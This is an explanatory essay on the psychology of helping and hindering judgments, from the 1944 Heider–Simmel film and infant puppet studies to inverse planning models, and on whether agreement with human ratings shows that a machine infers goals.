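# Testing machine social reasoning against human judgments of helping and hindering

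## What helper and hinderer displays are and what they measure

Helper and hinderer displays are short scenes, played with puppets or animated shapes, in which one character tries to reach a goal and another either advances that goal (the Helper) or blocks it (the Hinderer). Psychologists devised them to study how people, including infants too young to speak, interpret social behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence later used them to test machines. The researchers show a machine two moving agents, ask whether one is helping or hindering the other, and compare its answer with those of human viewers.

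A machine that answers "helping" where people do may have inferred what one agent wanted and recognized that the other was bringing it about, or it may only have detected a feature of the movement that tends to go with that word. The displays are simple enough that either is possible, and choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the displays measure.

### The film of 1944

Helper and hinderer displays go back to a film of about two and a half minutes, described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on an illuminated glass plate, and shot the film frame by frame, moving the figures slightly between exposures. The film also shows a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The large triangle fights the small one and wins, while the disc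 slips into the rectangle. The large triangle follows the disc in, shuts the door and chases it. Then the small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the large triangle inside. The large triangle gets out, chases them twice around the rectangle, loses them, and hits the rectangle's walls until they break. Heider and Simmel described the plot in similar terms because a purely geometrical account would have been "too complicated and too difficult to understand".

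Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film and wrote down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The one who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he". A second group of 36 was told to treat the movements as human actions and answered questions about them. In this group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

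Viewers used the rest of the story to decide what a movement meant. When one shape moves along behind another, for example, it may be chasing or following. Heider and Simmel wrote that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". Labels based only on distances and directions may therefore be unreliable.

Heider and Simmel said they wanted to find out how responses to the film depended on what was on the screen, not whether the responses were correct. A later experimenter would probably say the small triangle is helping when it opens the door for the cornered disc, but in 1944 Heider and Simmel did not ask viewers for that label or mark them wrong for leaving it out.

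### The hill study

*Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) tested whether infants of six and ten months are capable of social evaluation, which means liking or disliking an agent for how it treated a third party. This is more than recognising what the agent did. Infants cannot write down what they saw, so the experimenters let them reach for a puppet.

The infants sat on a parent's lap in front of a stage with a green hill on it. The characters were flat wooden shapes with large googly eyes. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the show in detail. A red circle, the Climber, starts at the bottom with its pupils fixed so that it seems to gaze uphill. It easily climbs a gentle slope to a landing and wiggles there. Then it tries the steep part, gets a third of the way and comes back down. On its second try it gets two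 thirds of the way before coming down again. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it drops, as if struggling against gravity. On the third attempt, in some showings, the Helper comes in from below and bumps the Climber up twice to the top, where the Climber bounces as though pleased. In the others, the Hinderer comes in from above and bumps the Climber down twice, and the Climber rolls end over end to the bottom. The Helper and Hinderer were usually a blue square and a yellow triangle, and the experimenters swapped the roles between infants so that a liking for squares could not produce the result.

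Each infant watched the two events in alternation until it lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. Hamlin and her co-authors decided beforehand to stop when looking time over three consecutive events had fallen to half of what it was over the first three, or when the infant had seen 14 events. The infant then chose between the two characters. When Hamlin reran the procedure for the 2015 paper, an experimenter who did not know which character had helped held out a board with the two figures about 30 centimetres apart, asked "Who do you like?", and counted the first figure the infant touched while looking at it as the infant's choice.

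In the 2007 study, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If the infants had chosen at random, results favoring the Helper at least this strongly would occur about 2 times in 10,000 for the younger group and 2 times in 1,000 for the older group.

Hamlin and colleagues ran a nonsocial control to test whether infants simply prefer things that push upward. The control display had much the same pushes but no agent with a goal, because the red circle had no eyes and never moved by itself. One character pushed it up the hill and the other pushed it down. In a new group of infants, 6 of 12 ten-month-olds and 4 of 12 six-month-olds reached for the upward pusher. Neither figure is above chance, and both differ significantly from the figures for the original hill display. A simple preference for upward motion therefore does not explain the original result. The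 control does not rule out explanations based on other differences between the helping and hindering events, such as the Climber's bounce at the top, and researchers have argued about those since.

Another experiment paired the Helper or the Hinderer with a neutral character, which travelled the same path without touching the Climber. In each age group, 7 of 8 infants preferred the Helper to the neutral character, and 7 of 8 preferred the neutral character to the Hinderer. Infants seemed to be both drawn to the Helper and put off by the Hinderer.

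The study also measured looking time, since infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The experimenters had the Climber move beside the Helper or the Hinderer and timed how long the infants looked. Ten-month-olds looked longer when the Climber joined the Hinderer (4.96 seconds, against 3.82 for the Helper). Six-month-olds showed no reliable difference, although every one of them had reached for the Helper. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants can evaluate individuals before they can work out how someone else would evaluate those individuals.

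In the abstract of the 2007 paper, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom go further, suggesting that the capacity may be a foundation for moral thought and that its early appearance supports the view that it is a biological adaptation. These are broad claims for a study of 84 infants in groups of 8 to 16. Parents in the main experiment, unlike those in the control, were also not told to close their eyes while their infants chose. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 laboratories repeated the hill show and did not find the preference.

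### A reach, a judgment and an output

An infant's reach expresses a preference, whereas an adult's label is a judgment about what happened, and an adult can answer "helping" and still dislike the Helper. A machine's label is an output that can be right or wrong only relative to an answer key that someone has chosen.

A program's answers can be scored against human judgments. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, showed 20 adults clips of two agents in a maze and asked them to pick the larger agent's goal from four options: get to the flower, get to the tree, help the smaller agent, or hinder it. They then compared a program's answers with the adults' averages. Answers could also be scored against the plot the animator meant to depict. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a follow-up to the 1944 experiment, provides suitable material: 32 new videos designed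 to depict various social plots, which were shown to 66 people. The two standards can produce different scores. Heider and Simmel's viewer who saw an angry mother gave a rare answer, which counts against her if the other viewers are the standard, but if the animator's intention is the standard, she is wrong only if Heider and Simmel meant to depict something else.

An infant's reach doesn't measure the same thing as an adult's label. To reach for the Helper because it helped, an infant has to recognise that it helped and also has to care. An infant that reaches at random may have failed at either step. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, argue that recognising an action's goal and evaluating the action are distinct operations, and that the reaching test does not separate them. For example, infants preferred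 a Helper that knew what the other agent wanted, but showed no such preference when the Helper did not know. They may not count unwitting aid as help, or they may count it but have no wish to associate with an unwitting aide, and the reach would be the same in either case. The test also assumes that an infant who sees the Helper be nice to the Climber will expect it to be nice to others, including the infant, and Schlingloff-Nemecz and her co-authors know of no good account of why infants should expect this.

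One way round the problem is to measure infants' expectations. In *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025) showed 52 infants aged 14 and 15 months a target character struggling to push a boulder up a hill. One character helped it and another hindered it. Both characters then took turns helping the same target in a new setting. The infants looked longer when the former Hinderer helped, so they had evidently told the two apart, whichever one they might have reached for. Another 52 infants showed no such difference when the target in the new setting was a stranger. Pepe and colleagues take this as a sign that infants learn more about the relationship between two characters than about how nice one character is in general. These infants were much older than Hamlin's, so the result does not prove that six-month-olds recognise helping.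 But it does mean that infants who don't prefer the Helper may still recognise what the Helper did.

The distinction between reaching for a puppet and attributing a goal was already blurred when the infant research and the machine research met. Ullman and his co-authors open their 2009 paper by citing the 1944 film and the 2007 infant study as motivation for a formal account of helping and hindering. They take the infant work to suggest that six-month-olds make "the same sort of complex social goal attributions" as adults. But Hamlin's infants reached for a puppet, and goal attribution is one of several possible explanations for that. Ullman and colleagues mention another, which is that an infant might judge that a triangle is helping a circle merely because it pushes the circle the way the circle was last moving on its own. Their program used inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal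 by finding the goal that would make its actions a sensible plan. They scored the program against adults, so its score does not depend on the infant findings. The infant study gave them a reason to think that the task draws on something basic in human social life.

### The vocabulary of scoring

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. Someone who watches the Climber slide back twice and predicts that it will try a third time because it wants to reach the top is using theory of mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe the ability as a mapping from an agent's observed actions to the mental states that caused them. They point out that psychologists also use the term for one account of how people do this mapping, and much of the disagreement about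 machines comes from switching between the two uses.

Agreement is how closely a model's answers match people's. Researchers may measure it as the share of labels that match. After the full videos, for example, Ullman's program and the adults favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 scenarios. Another measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the model's ratings rise and fall in a straight line with people's. For the same videos, r was 0.97.

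Correlation with people's judgments and agreement with their preferred label can differ widely. Suppose people put the probability of "helping" in three scenes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a model assigns 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The correlation is perfect, but if "hindering" is the only alternative, the model gives it the higher probability in every scene and so matches people's preferred label in only one of the three.

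The score to expect from a program depends on how much people agree with each other. Split-half correlation estimates this agreement by measuring how well one random half of the human raters predicts the other half. With 20 adults, researchers would average the ratings within each group of ten, then correlate the two sets of averages across all the scenes. Ten raters give a noisier average than twenty, so researchers often adjust the figure upward with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns a split-half correlation of 0.80 into about 0.89 for the whole group. Ullman and his co-authors give no split-half figure, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the program's errors and how much from noise among the raters.

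A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can produce high and stable scores without it. For example, a help-or-hinder test built only from hill shows would lack construct validity if a machine could get full marks by reporting whether the Climber finished higher or lower than it began.

Much of the dispute about these tests is over construct validity, or whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Some argue that if a model's labels match people's across many scenes in which helping looks different each time, the model is most likely inferring goals. Hu and her co-authors, who include Ullman from the 2009 paper, distinguish behaviour matching (giving the same answers as people) from computation matching (reaching them by the same kind of process), and argue that the first does not establish the second. Some psychologists think the infants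 in the 2007 study responded to movement rather than helping. A cue-based model, which predicts labels from visible features such as distance and direction without representing goals, might also match people well enough to make the test uninformative. The human labels are open to question too, since people may mean more than one thing by "help" or "hinder". Someone can also accept that a machine has correctly inferred another agent's goal but deny that this is evidence of how the machine will act, because obstructing a goal also requires knowing what it is.

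## The case that agreement with people is good evidence

Researchers who work on inverse planning count only one kind of match with people as evidence. They collect people's judgments of a set of scenes as degrees of confidence, then build an inverse planning model and a cue-based rival. If the inverse planning model predicts how people's confidence rises and falls from scene to scene, and the rival cannot, the researchers conclude that people are reasoning about goals.

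Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, explains that the rival model helps determine whether reasoning about minds is necessary to explain people's answers, or whether something simpler would do. Baker also wants a formal model because a psychologist who holds only that people attribute goals must use her own intuitions to work out what the theory predicts for a particular scene, and those intuitions are what the theory is meant to explain. A program's predictions follow instead from assumptions that anyone can read.

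So far, this argument is about people. We already know that an inverse planning program represents goals, because its programmers put them there. Extending the argument to a machine whose workings are unknown, such as a neural network trained on examples, takes a further step. If people's answers follow a pattern that goal inference produces and simpler methods don't, then a machine that reproduces the pattern is probably inferring goals too. That step is only as strong as the evidence that simpler methods don't produce the pattern, which depends on how good the simpler methods tested were.

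### From goals to actions

The program that Ullman and colleagues tested starts from a theory of how two kinds of agent act. A simple agent wants an object, such as the flower, and ignores what others want. A complex agent may want an object too, or it may instead want to help or hinder the simple agent, and it can predict what the simple agent will do. In the videos, the simple agent is the smaller one, called Small, and the complex agent is the larger one, called Large. Large can push Small and shift boulders, and its moves always succeed. Small can't push anything, and about 40% of its moves fail.

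Each agent faces a Markov decision problem, which describes a situation that requires a series of choices. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards and costs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the score and where the ball lies, an action is a choice of club and shot, the ball may not land where the player aims it, and every stroke has a cost of 1. A sensible golfer picks shots that keep the expected total cost low. In the maze, the state is the positions of the agents and the boulder. An agent can move in four directions at a cost of 1 or stay put at a cost of 0.1.

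An agent that wants the flower gets a reward for being near it. How near it must be depends on the kind of goal. A drinking fountain is useful only to someone standing beside it, but people can enjoy a flower from across a room. The program can therefore limit the reward to one square, or spread it over a room or the whole maze so that it fades with distance.

For a Large that wants to help or hinder, Ullman and colleagues define the reward like this:

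reward to Large = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's action)

The weight ρ is positive if Large is helping and negative if it is hindering, and its size is how much Large cares. A Hinderer therefore needs the same estimate of Small's prospects as a Helper, but gives it the opposite sign. To make that estimate, Large has to predict what Small will do next given what Small wants.

The formula defines helping by its effect on Small's expected reward, without mentioning pushing, blocking or any other movement. Pushing Small towards the flower and getting out of Small's way both count as helping if they raise that reward. The main attraction of this approach is that it applies to any situation that someone can write down as a decision problem, whereas a list of helpful movements would need a new entry for every new situation.

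Real agents don't always do what is best for them, so the program assumes that they choose by a softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action's value includes everything the agent can expect to follow from it, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. The agent picks at random if β is zero, and picks the best action more reliably as β increases. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2.

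### From actions back to goals

An observer has the opposite problem, since the actions are visible and the goal is not. Bayes' rule turns the theory round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable to the extent that an agent with that goal would have been likely to act as this one did.

Suppose a boulder blocks B's way to the flower, and A can clear it. Clearing the boulder raises B's expected reward from 0 to 1 and lowers A's own reward by 0.2. Doing nothing is worth 0. The maze involves the same kind of calculation, but with more complicated numbers.

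If A is helping, with a weight of +1, clearing the boulder is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to A. With β at 2, the probability that A clears it is

e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0) = 4.95 / 5.95 ≈ 0.83

If A is hindering, with a weight of −1, clearing the boulder is worth −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, and the probability is

e^−2.4 / (e^−2.4 + e^0) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08

An observer who first thinks helping and hindering are equally likely, then sees A clear the boulder, should raise the probability of helping to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.08), or about 0.91. A second act that is equally strong evidence of helping would raise it to 0.99.

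The result depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose A might also want the flower or the tree for itself, and the boulder blocks neither. If A has either of those goals, clearing the boulder wastes 0.2, and the softmax rule gives that action a probability of 0.40. If all four goals start out equally likely, the probability that A is helping is only 0.48 after it clears the boulder. The flower and tree goals have a probability of 0.23 each, and hindering has 0.05. The observer can nearly rule out hindering, but A may have wanted the flower or the tree and cleared the boulder by mistake.

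The program makes this calculation over a whole sequence of moves. It can do this without being given Small's goal, because it adds up the probabilities for each goal that Small might have.

### The maze experiment

Ullman and colleagues made 24 scenarios in a maze with a flower and a tree, 12 of which also had a boulder. They showed each video in full and cut off at three earlier points, which gave 96 clips. After each clip, 20 adults chose one of the four goals for Large and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. The researchers weighted the answers by confidence and averaged them into a probability for each goal.

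The scenarios are designed so that helping looks different from one to the next. In one, Large shifts the boulder out of Small's path and then pushes Small onto the flower. In others, Large only has to move aside. Many clips also stop while Large's behaviour still fits several goals. In scenario 6, Large passes over both objects, so for seven frames it may simply want one of them, and then it steps into Small's way.

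The rival model used ten cues, which covered how far Large had just moved, how far it was from Small and from each object, how each of these had changed, and how far Small was from each object. The researchers used regression to fit the cues' weights to people's average answers. This gave the rival an advantage, since it was tested on the same answers.

| Correlation with people's judgments | Inverse planning | Cue-based |
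|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Telling help from hinder | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All four goals, full videos only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The overall gap between 0.83 and 0.77 is not large. Ullman and colleagues conclude that their model fits more closely for nonsocial goals as well as social ones, but in their own figures the cue-based model did better on the nonsocial goals, the flower and the tree.

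The case rests on judgments of helping and hindering, where the two models differed. In many clips, people were almost certain whether Large was helping or hindering Small. The inverse planning model gave similarly high probabilities, while the cue-based model gave helping and hindering about equal probabilities. In scenario 6, the cue-based model rated hindering somewhat more likely when Large moved into Small's way, but eight frames later it still did not clearly favor hindering over helping. Both models were equally good at telling social goals from object goals (r = 0.84), probably because an agent that moves away from both objects is unlikely to want either.

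The cue-based model also did poorly on scenarios unlike those it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it fell to 0.36. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had so many adjustable weights that it captured quirks of the scenes it was fitted to. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the two models differ in kind, because a person who understands helping does not have to relearn it when a boulder appears. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the paper gives no separate figures for the inverse planning program on the same two sets, and the researchers chose some of that program's settings with all the scenarios available to them.

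In scenario 5, Small is at the entrance to the room with the flower and trying to get in. Large comes up from below, pushes Small one step towards the flower, and then goes to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the program did not. Small was so close to the flower that it hardly needed the push, so a Helper could just as well have stayed put and saved the effort.

The boulder example shows how this happens. Suppose B can already expect a reward of 0.9 and A's action raises it to 1. The action is now worth −0.1 to a Helper and −0.3 to a Hinderer, who take it with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, so the probability of helping is only 0.56. People evidently give credit for a push in the right direction even when it makes little difference. They may be judging what Large meant to do rather than what it achieved, which would fit a theory based on minds. But the crude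 rule that pushing someone towards what they want is helping also gives the human answer here, and it is much simpler.

Ullman and colleagues also note that their Helper acts only if Small has some chance of a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help with a cause they think is lost. They suggest that a Helper might care about both the reward and how promising Small's position is.

### Same movements, different answers

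An overall correlation is a crude way to tell two models apart, because most scenes are easy and any reasonable model gets them right. Baker and colleagues found this in a 2009 study in which 16 people watched a single agent move through a maze and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. An inverse planning model that allowed the agent to change its mind correlated with people's judgments at 0.97, and a heuristic based only on the agent's latest move correlated at 0.96. Two other inverse planning models, which did not allow changes of mind, did worse than the heuristic, at 0.82 and 0.93.

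The difference between 0.97 and 0.96 came from a small group of trials. In these trials the wall had a gap, and whether the agent went through the gap or round the wall was a clue to its destination. In many of them, the agent's latest move fitted two destinations equally well. In one typical case the agent went round, and people rated the destination that explained the detour nearly twice as likely as the other. The better planning model gave similar ratings, while the heuristic rated the two about equal. A tester who looked only at the overall figures would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

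Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum had already used this idea in designing an experiment for *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008). They showed 20 people 56 short animations of a red dot and a green dot in a maze with a wall. For each dot, people said that it was approaching the other, that it was avoiding the other, or that it was impossible to tell. In three of the seven layouts, the dots made exactly the same movements and only the gaps in the wall differed.

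People's answers changed with the layout. When the gap was on one side of the maze, they couldn't tell what the red dot was after, but when it was on the other side, the same movement looked like an approach. In another layout, the red dot didn't use an exit behind it, and people were confident that it was approaching the green dot. When the exit was removed, they were no longer sure. The inverse planning model's answers changed in the same way. The motion-cue model could only give the same answer each time, because the movements were the same.

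This is stronger evidence than a difference between two correlations. A rule based only on how the dots move relative to each other must give the same answer for identical movements, however well it is tuned. A rule could also include the gap. But a gap matters because of where it would let an agent go, and a rule that represents where agents could have gone, and what they would have gained by going there, is already close to a model of planning.

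Baker and colleagues had two versions of their planning model in the 2008 study. In one, each dot treats the other as moving at random, and in the other, each dot anticipates what the other wants. The two versions made similar predictions for these animations, so the results do not show that people think the dots consider each other's goals, which an agent must do to help someone on purpose. The researchers end the paper by naming helping and hindering as the next step, and three of them co-wrote the 2009 study.

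Another laboratory found the same type of evidence. In both maze studies of social goals, the experimenters told people that the agents knew the whole layout. Tauber and Steyvers (2011) dropped that assumption in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*. They showed 28 students 128 animations of a cop and a robber and asked which one the moving agent was. The students could see everything, but the agents could see only what was in front of them and not hidden by a wall or a closed door. When the moving agent had a clear view of the other and moved towards it, nearly everyone answered "cop". When a wall stood between them, the same movement left people unsure. Models that tracked what the agent could have seen predicted the answers better than one in which the agent knew everything. If people had been matching movements to labels, they would have had no reason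 to consider what the agent could see.

Ullman and colleagues report no matched pairs of this sort for help and hinder. They report instead that helping took several visible forms and that the program recognized most of them. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a whole class of rival accounts the way the 2008 design did.

### Limits of the maze study

Twenty raters is a small sample. If people in general are evenly divided over a clip, a sample of 20 will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. The 96 clips also come from only 24 videos, so they are not 96 independent tests. The paper gives no margins of error for the correlations, so a difference like 0.83 versus 0.77 is hard to interpret. The larger gap of about 0.15 to 0.2 on help and hinder is easier to interpret.

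The choice of settings is a more serious weakness. Ullman and colleagues took β from earlier work, but they chose the ranges for three other settings because those ranges gave a good fit. These settings were how strongly an agent wants an object, how far the object's reward spreads, and how much Large cares about Small. The program averages over each range and cannot be tuned to the human answers clip by clip, so it had much less freedom than the cue-based model. But some of the match is due to the choice of ranges, and the paper doesn't show how much. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) follows a stricter practice. The researchers fixed the settings of its inverse planning model in advance, kept them the same across four experiments and never fitted them to human behaviour.

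People could also give only four answers. They could not say that Large was playing, guarding the flower or bumping into Small by accident, and unlike the viewers of the dots in 2008, they could not say that they didn't know. The program had the same four options, so it only had to decide when helping was the best explanation, without having to come up with the idea of helping. Viewers of the 1944 film could write what they liked, and they disagreed a good deal about motives. If the people in the maze study had answered in their own words, they might have agreed less with each other and with the program.

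The forced choice also affects what the averages mean. If the average for "help" is 0.5, all 20 people may have been torn, or ten may have been sure of help and ten sure of something else. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) makes this point with The Dress, a photograph whose colours people see in two different ways. Averaging their answers suggests uncertainty, even though each viewer is quite sure. The paper recommends asking every rater for a graded judgment. The confidence ratings in the maze study only partly follow this advice, because each person still had to name a single goal.

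The rival's ten cues don't include whether Small is getting closer to an object or who pushed whom. Anyone looking for a short cut to identifying helping would probably try those two first. The experiment shows that these ten cues are not enough to tell helping from hindering, but it doesn't show that every set of cues would fail.

### Current work

Researchers later studied help-or-hinder judgments in animations with simulated physics, using a test set called PHASE and an inverse planning model called SIMPLE. Other researchers applied the method to new kinds of judgment. Two studies from 2026 address several weaknesses of the maze study, although neither covers helping or hindering.

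Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, ran six experiments with 1,554 adults and published their plans in advance. Participants read short stories in which, for instance, two characters at a food truck bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to cut it, or leave. In some experiments, participants judged how intimate the two were. The paper's model uses the same softmax choice and Bayesian step as the maze program. An action's value is the pair's benefit from it minus both the effort and a discomfort that shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate.

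This study compares the full model with a direct-cue model that treats sharing saliva as a sign of intimacy. The direct-cue model predicted the direction of people's judgments correctly. But people drew a weaker conclusion about intimacy when the characters badly wanted the burrito or when a knife was hard to find, since either would explain the shared bites, and only the full model captured this effect. In the experiments on judging relationships, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.987 on stories left out of the fitting, compared with a split-half correlation of 0.997 among the raters. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments about other situations, such as sharing a sleeping bag or lending an unlocked phone, with a correlation of 0.977. A cue-based model failed in 2009 when it had to transfer to new scenes, so this result is useful evidence for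 the full model.

These correlations make the model look slightly better than it is. Chen and colleagues computed them on averages over 16 stories, which hides errors on individual stories. After looking at the model's errors, they also added a rule that gives more weight to alternatives relevant to the question. And a language model listed and rated the things the characters could have done instead, so the results don't come from the planning model alone.

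Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, replace the dot in a maze with an agent that has a body. Their model, GenEA, plans at three levels. It chooses an action such as picking up a block, works out how the arm must move, and simulates what gravity will then do to the other blocks. It favours plans that take less energy, and it infers goals by comparing the plans that would lead to each.

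Three preregistered experiments, each with 60 participants, compared GenEA's judgments with people's. In the first, people either saw a hand reach for a block and judged which of two structures the person was building, or saw the finished structure and judged which block the person had picked up first. GenEA's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88. The correlation was 0.93 for judging whether someone had used one hand or two, and 0.91 for judging how hard an obstacle course would be. GenEA did better than simple heuristics, a standard robotics planner without the physics, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The last result applies only to GPT-5, not to general-purpose models as a whole, and newer models have since overtaken it.

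The obstacle courses included seven matched pairs that differed only in whether some platforms were wood or stone. People and GenEA both rated the wooden versions harder, since a light platform tips more easily. The planner without physics did not distinguish between them. As with the dots in 2008, a pair of scenes that differ in only one respect shows what a model is missing more clearly than an overall score does.

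Shah and colleagues also measured response times. People took longer to choose when GenEA gave the two options similar probabilities, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in the two experiments with blocks. Response times depend on how people reach an answer as well as on the answer itself, so this match is partly separate evidence from the match in answers. The match in response times is weaker, however, and in the experiment about one hand or two, the planner without physics explained them about as well as GenEA did.

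Even so, they claim only to have identified the problem people solve, which is to work out goals and plans from a model of the body and its surroundings. They leave open how people solve it. Several smaller mechanisms in the mind, each solving part of the problem, might reach nearly the same answers, and the same could be true of a machine.

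## The case that agreement alone proves little

Hu and colleagues think researchers who test machines for theory of mind have focused too much on the answers a machine gives and too little on how it reaches them. They write about language models, which answer questions about written stories, but their argument applies just as well to a machine that watches one shape push another up a hill.

### Three meanings of "has theory of mind"

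A researcher who writes that a model "has theory of mind" may mean only that it gives the answers people give. A stronger claim is that it also uses the same computation as people to infer the mental states behind an action. The strongest claim is that this shared computation is theory-like, meaning that the model has a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and uses it to infer beliefs and desires from actions, as inverse planning programs do. Hu and colleagues treat the claims as nested, so that each includes the ones before it.

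Psychologists haven't settled how people infer one another's mental states, so a model that reasons from a theory doesn't necessarily compute the way people do. People may reason from a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible features to mental states. If they go straight from visible features, a cue-based model would be closer to human computation than an inverse planning program is.

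Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show how little a pass can mean. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places the subject in front of a mirror. If the subject reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot whose only rule is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass, and the engineer could then claim that either the robot recognises itself or the test never measured self-recognition in anyone.

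Neither conclusion follows, because what a pass shows depends on how else the test-taker could have passed. The test may work well for children, since nobody has programmed them with a rule about red dots. A neural network, however, could pass in much the same way as this robot, even though no engineer writes its rules by hand. Training rewards whatever produces the right answers, and a simple rule about movement that produces nearly all of them may be the easiest thing for a network to learn.

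### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A machine can also pass because the test has become part of its training. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and illustrate it with a model that solves multiplication problems by looking up answers in a table. If someone adds every problem the model gets wrong, its score keeps rising, but it is still only looking up answers. Something similar can happen when researchers publish stories that a language model gets wrong and the company that runs the model trains the next version on them. Writing new stories helps only for a while, because the company can train on those too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing downloadable models that can't be updated without users knowing, which excludes models available only through a company's own interface.

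A model may be able to guess the right answer even for a story it has never seen. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model that predicts Anne will look in the kitchen is right, but it may have answered that way only because forks are usually in kitchens. A second story, in which the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, would show whether the model's answer depends on where Anne left the fork or on where forks are usually kept.

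Researchers often alter familiar stories to catch this kind of guessing, but a model can fail the altered version for reasons unrelated to social reasoning. In one well-known story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think it holds chocolate. In the altered version the bag is transparent plastic, and some models that got the original right still answered that Sam would believe the label. They may have been unable to work out Sam's belief, or they may not have recognized that she could see the popcorn through the plastic, which would be a failure of physical reasoning. People also do worse on the altered stories, although language models' performance dropped more.

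A story's wording can also affect how readers answer. If it mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may suspect that the writer had a reason for saying so and give the bag's label too much weight. People watching a puppet show wouldn't have that suspicion. Hu and colleagues recommend that testers list what else each item demands, add a control for each demand, and test people on the same items instead of assuming they get everything right.

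### Ullman in 2009 and 2025

Tomer Ullman led the 2009 maze study, a central support for the view that agreement is good evidence, and he is the last of three authors on the 2025 paper. His work on both doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind.

The two papers are mostly compatible. The 2009 study used a program whose workings were known to learn about people. The 2025 paper is about machines whose workings are unknown, and it objects to inferring how they work from a score. It also recommends inverse planning as a guide for designing better tests.

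The 2009 study, however, also used matching answers to draw a conclusion about the process that produced them, in that case a process in people's heads. If matching answers can't show that a language model infers goals, they can't by themselves show that adults do. The two papers are consistent only if agreement is a matter of degree and counts for more when a serious rival has failed to achieve it. Hu and colleagues rightly decline to say whether inverse planning is the correct account of what people do.

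### A test with 100 clips

Suppose researchers have 100 clips of one agent helping or hindering another. In 90 of them, a movement cue and the agent's true goal point to the same label. In the other 10, they point to opposite labels, and people go by the goal. One model infers goals and agrees with people on 95% of all the clips. Another follows the cue and agrees with people on 95% of the 90 clips where the cue works, but only 5% of the 10 where it misleads.

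| Expected agreements with people | 90 clips where cue and goal match | 10 clips where they conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-inferring model | 85.5 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Cue-following model | 85.5 | 0.5 | 86 |

The models' scores differ only on the ten conflicting clips, where one scores 9.5 and the other 0.5. Someone who saw only the weaker model's overall score of 86 might well report that it understands helping nearly as well as people do.

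Bayes' rule shows how much each clip is worth as evidence:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | infers goals) / P(match | follows the cue)

For a clip where cue and goal point the same way, the fraction is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even ninety matches would not change the odds. For a conflicting clip, the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If someone initially thinks cue-following is 100 times as likely as goal inference, two matches on conflicting clips should lead them to think goal inference is about 3.6 times as likely as cue-following (19 × 19 / 100). This assumes that the clips are independent, but clips cut from the same video are not.

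How strongly agreement with human judgments supports a model depends on how likely a rival model was to agree too. A bigger test doesn't help if both models give the same answers on the new clips. If they conflict on only 2 clips in 100, their expected scores are 95 and 93.2, while chance alone typically moves either score by about 2 points.

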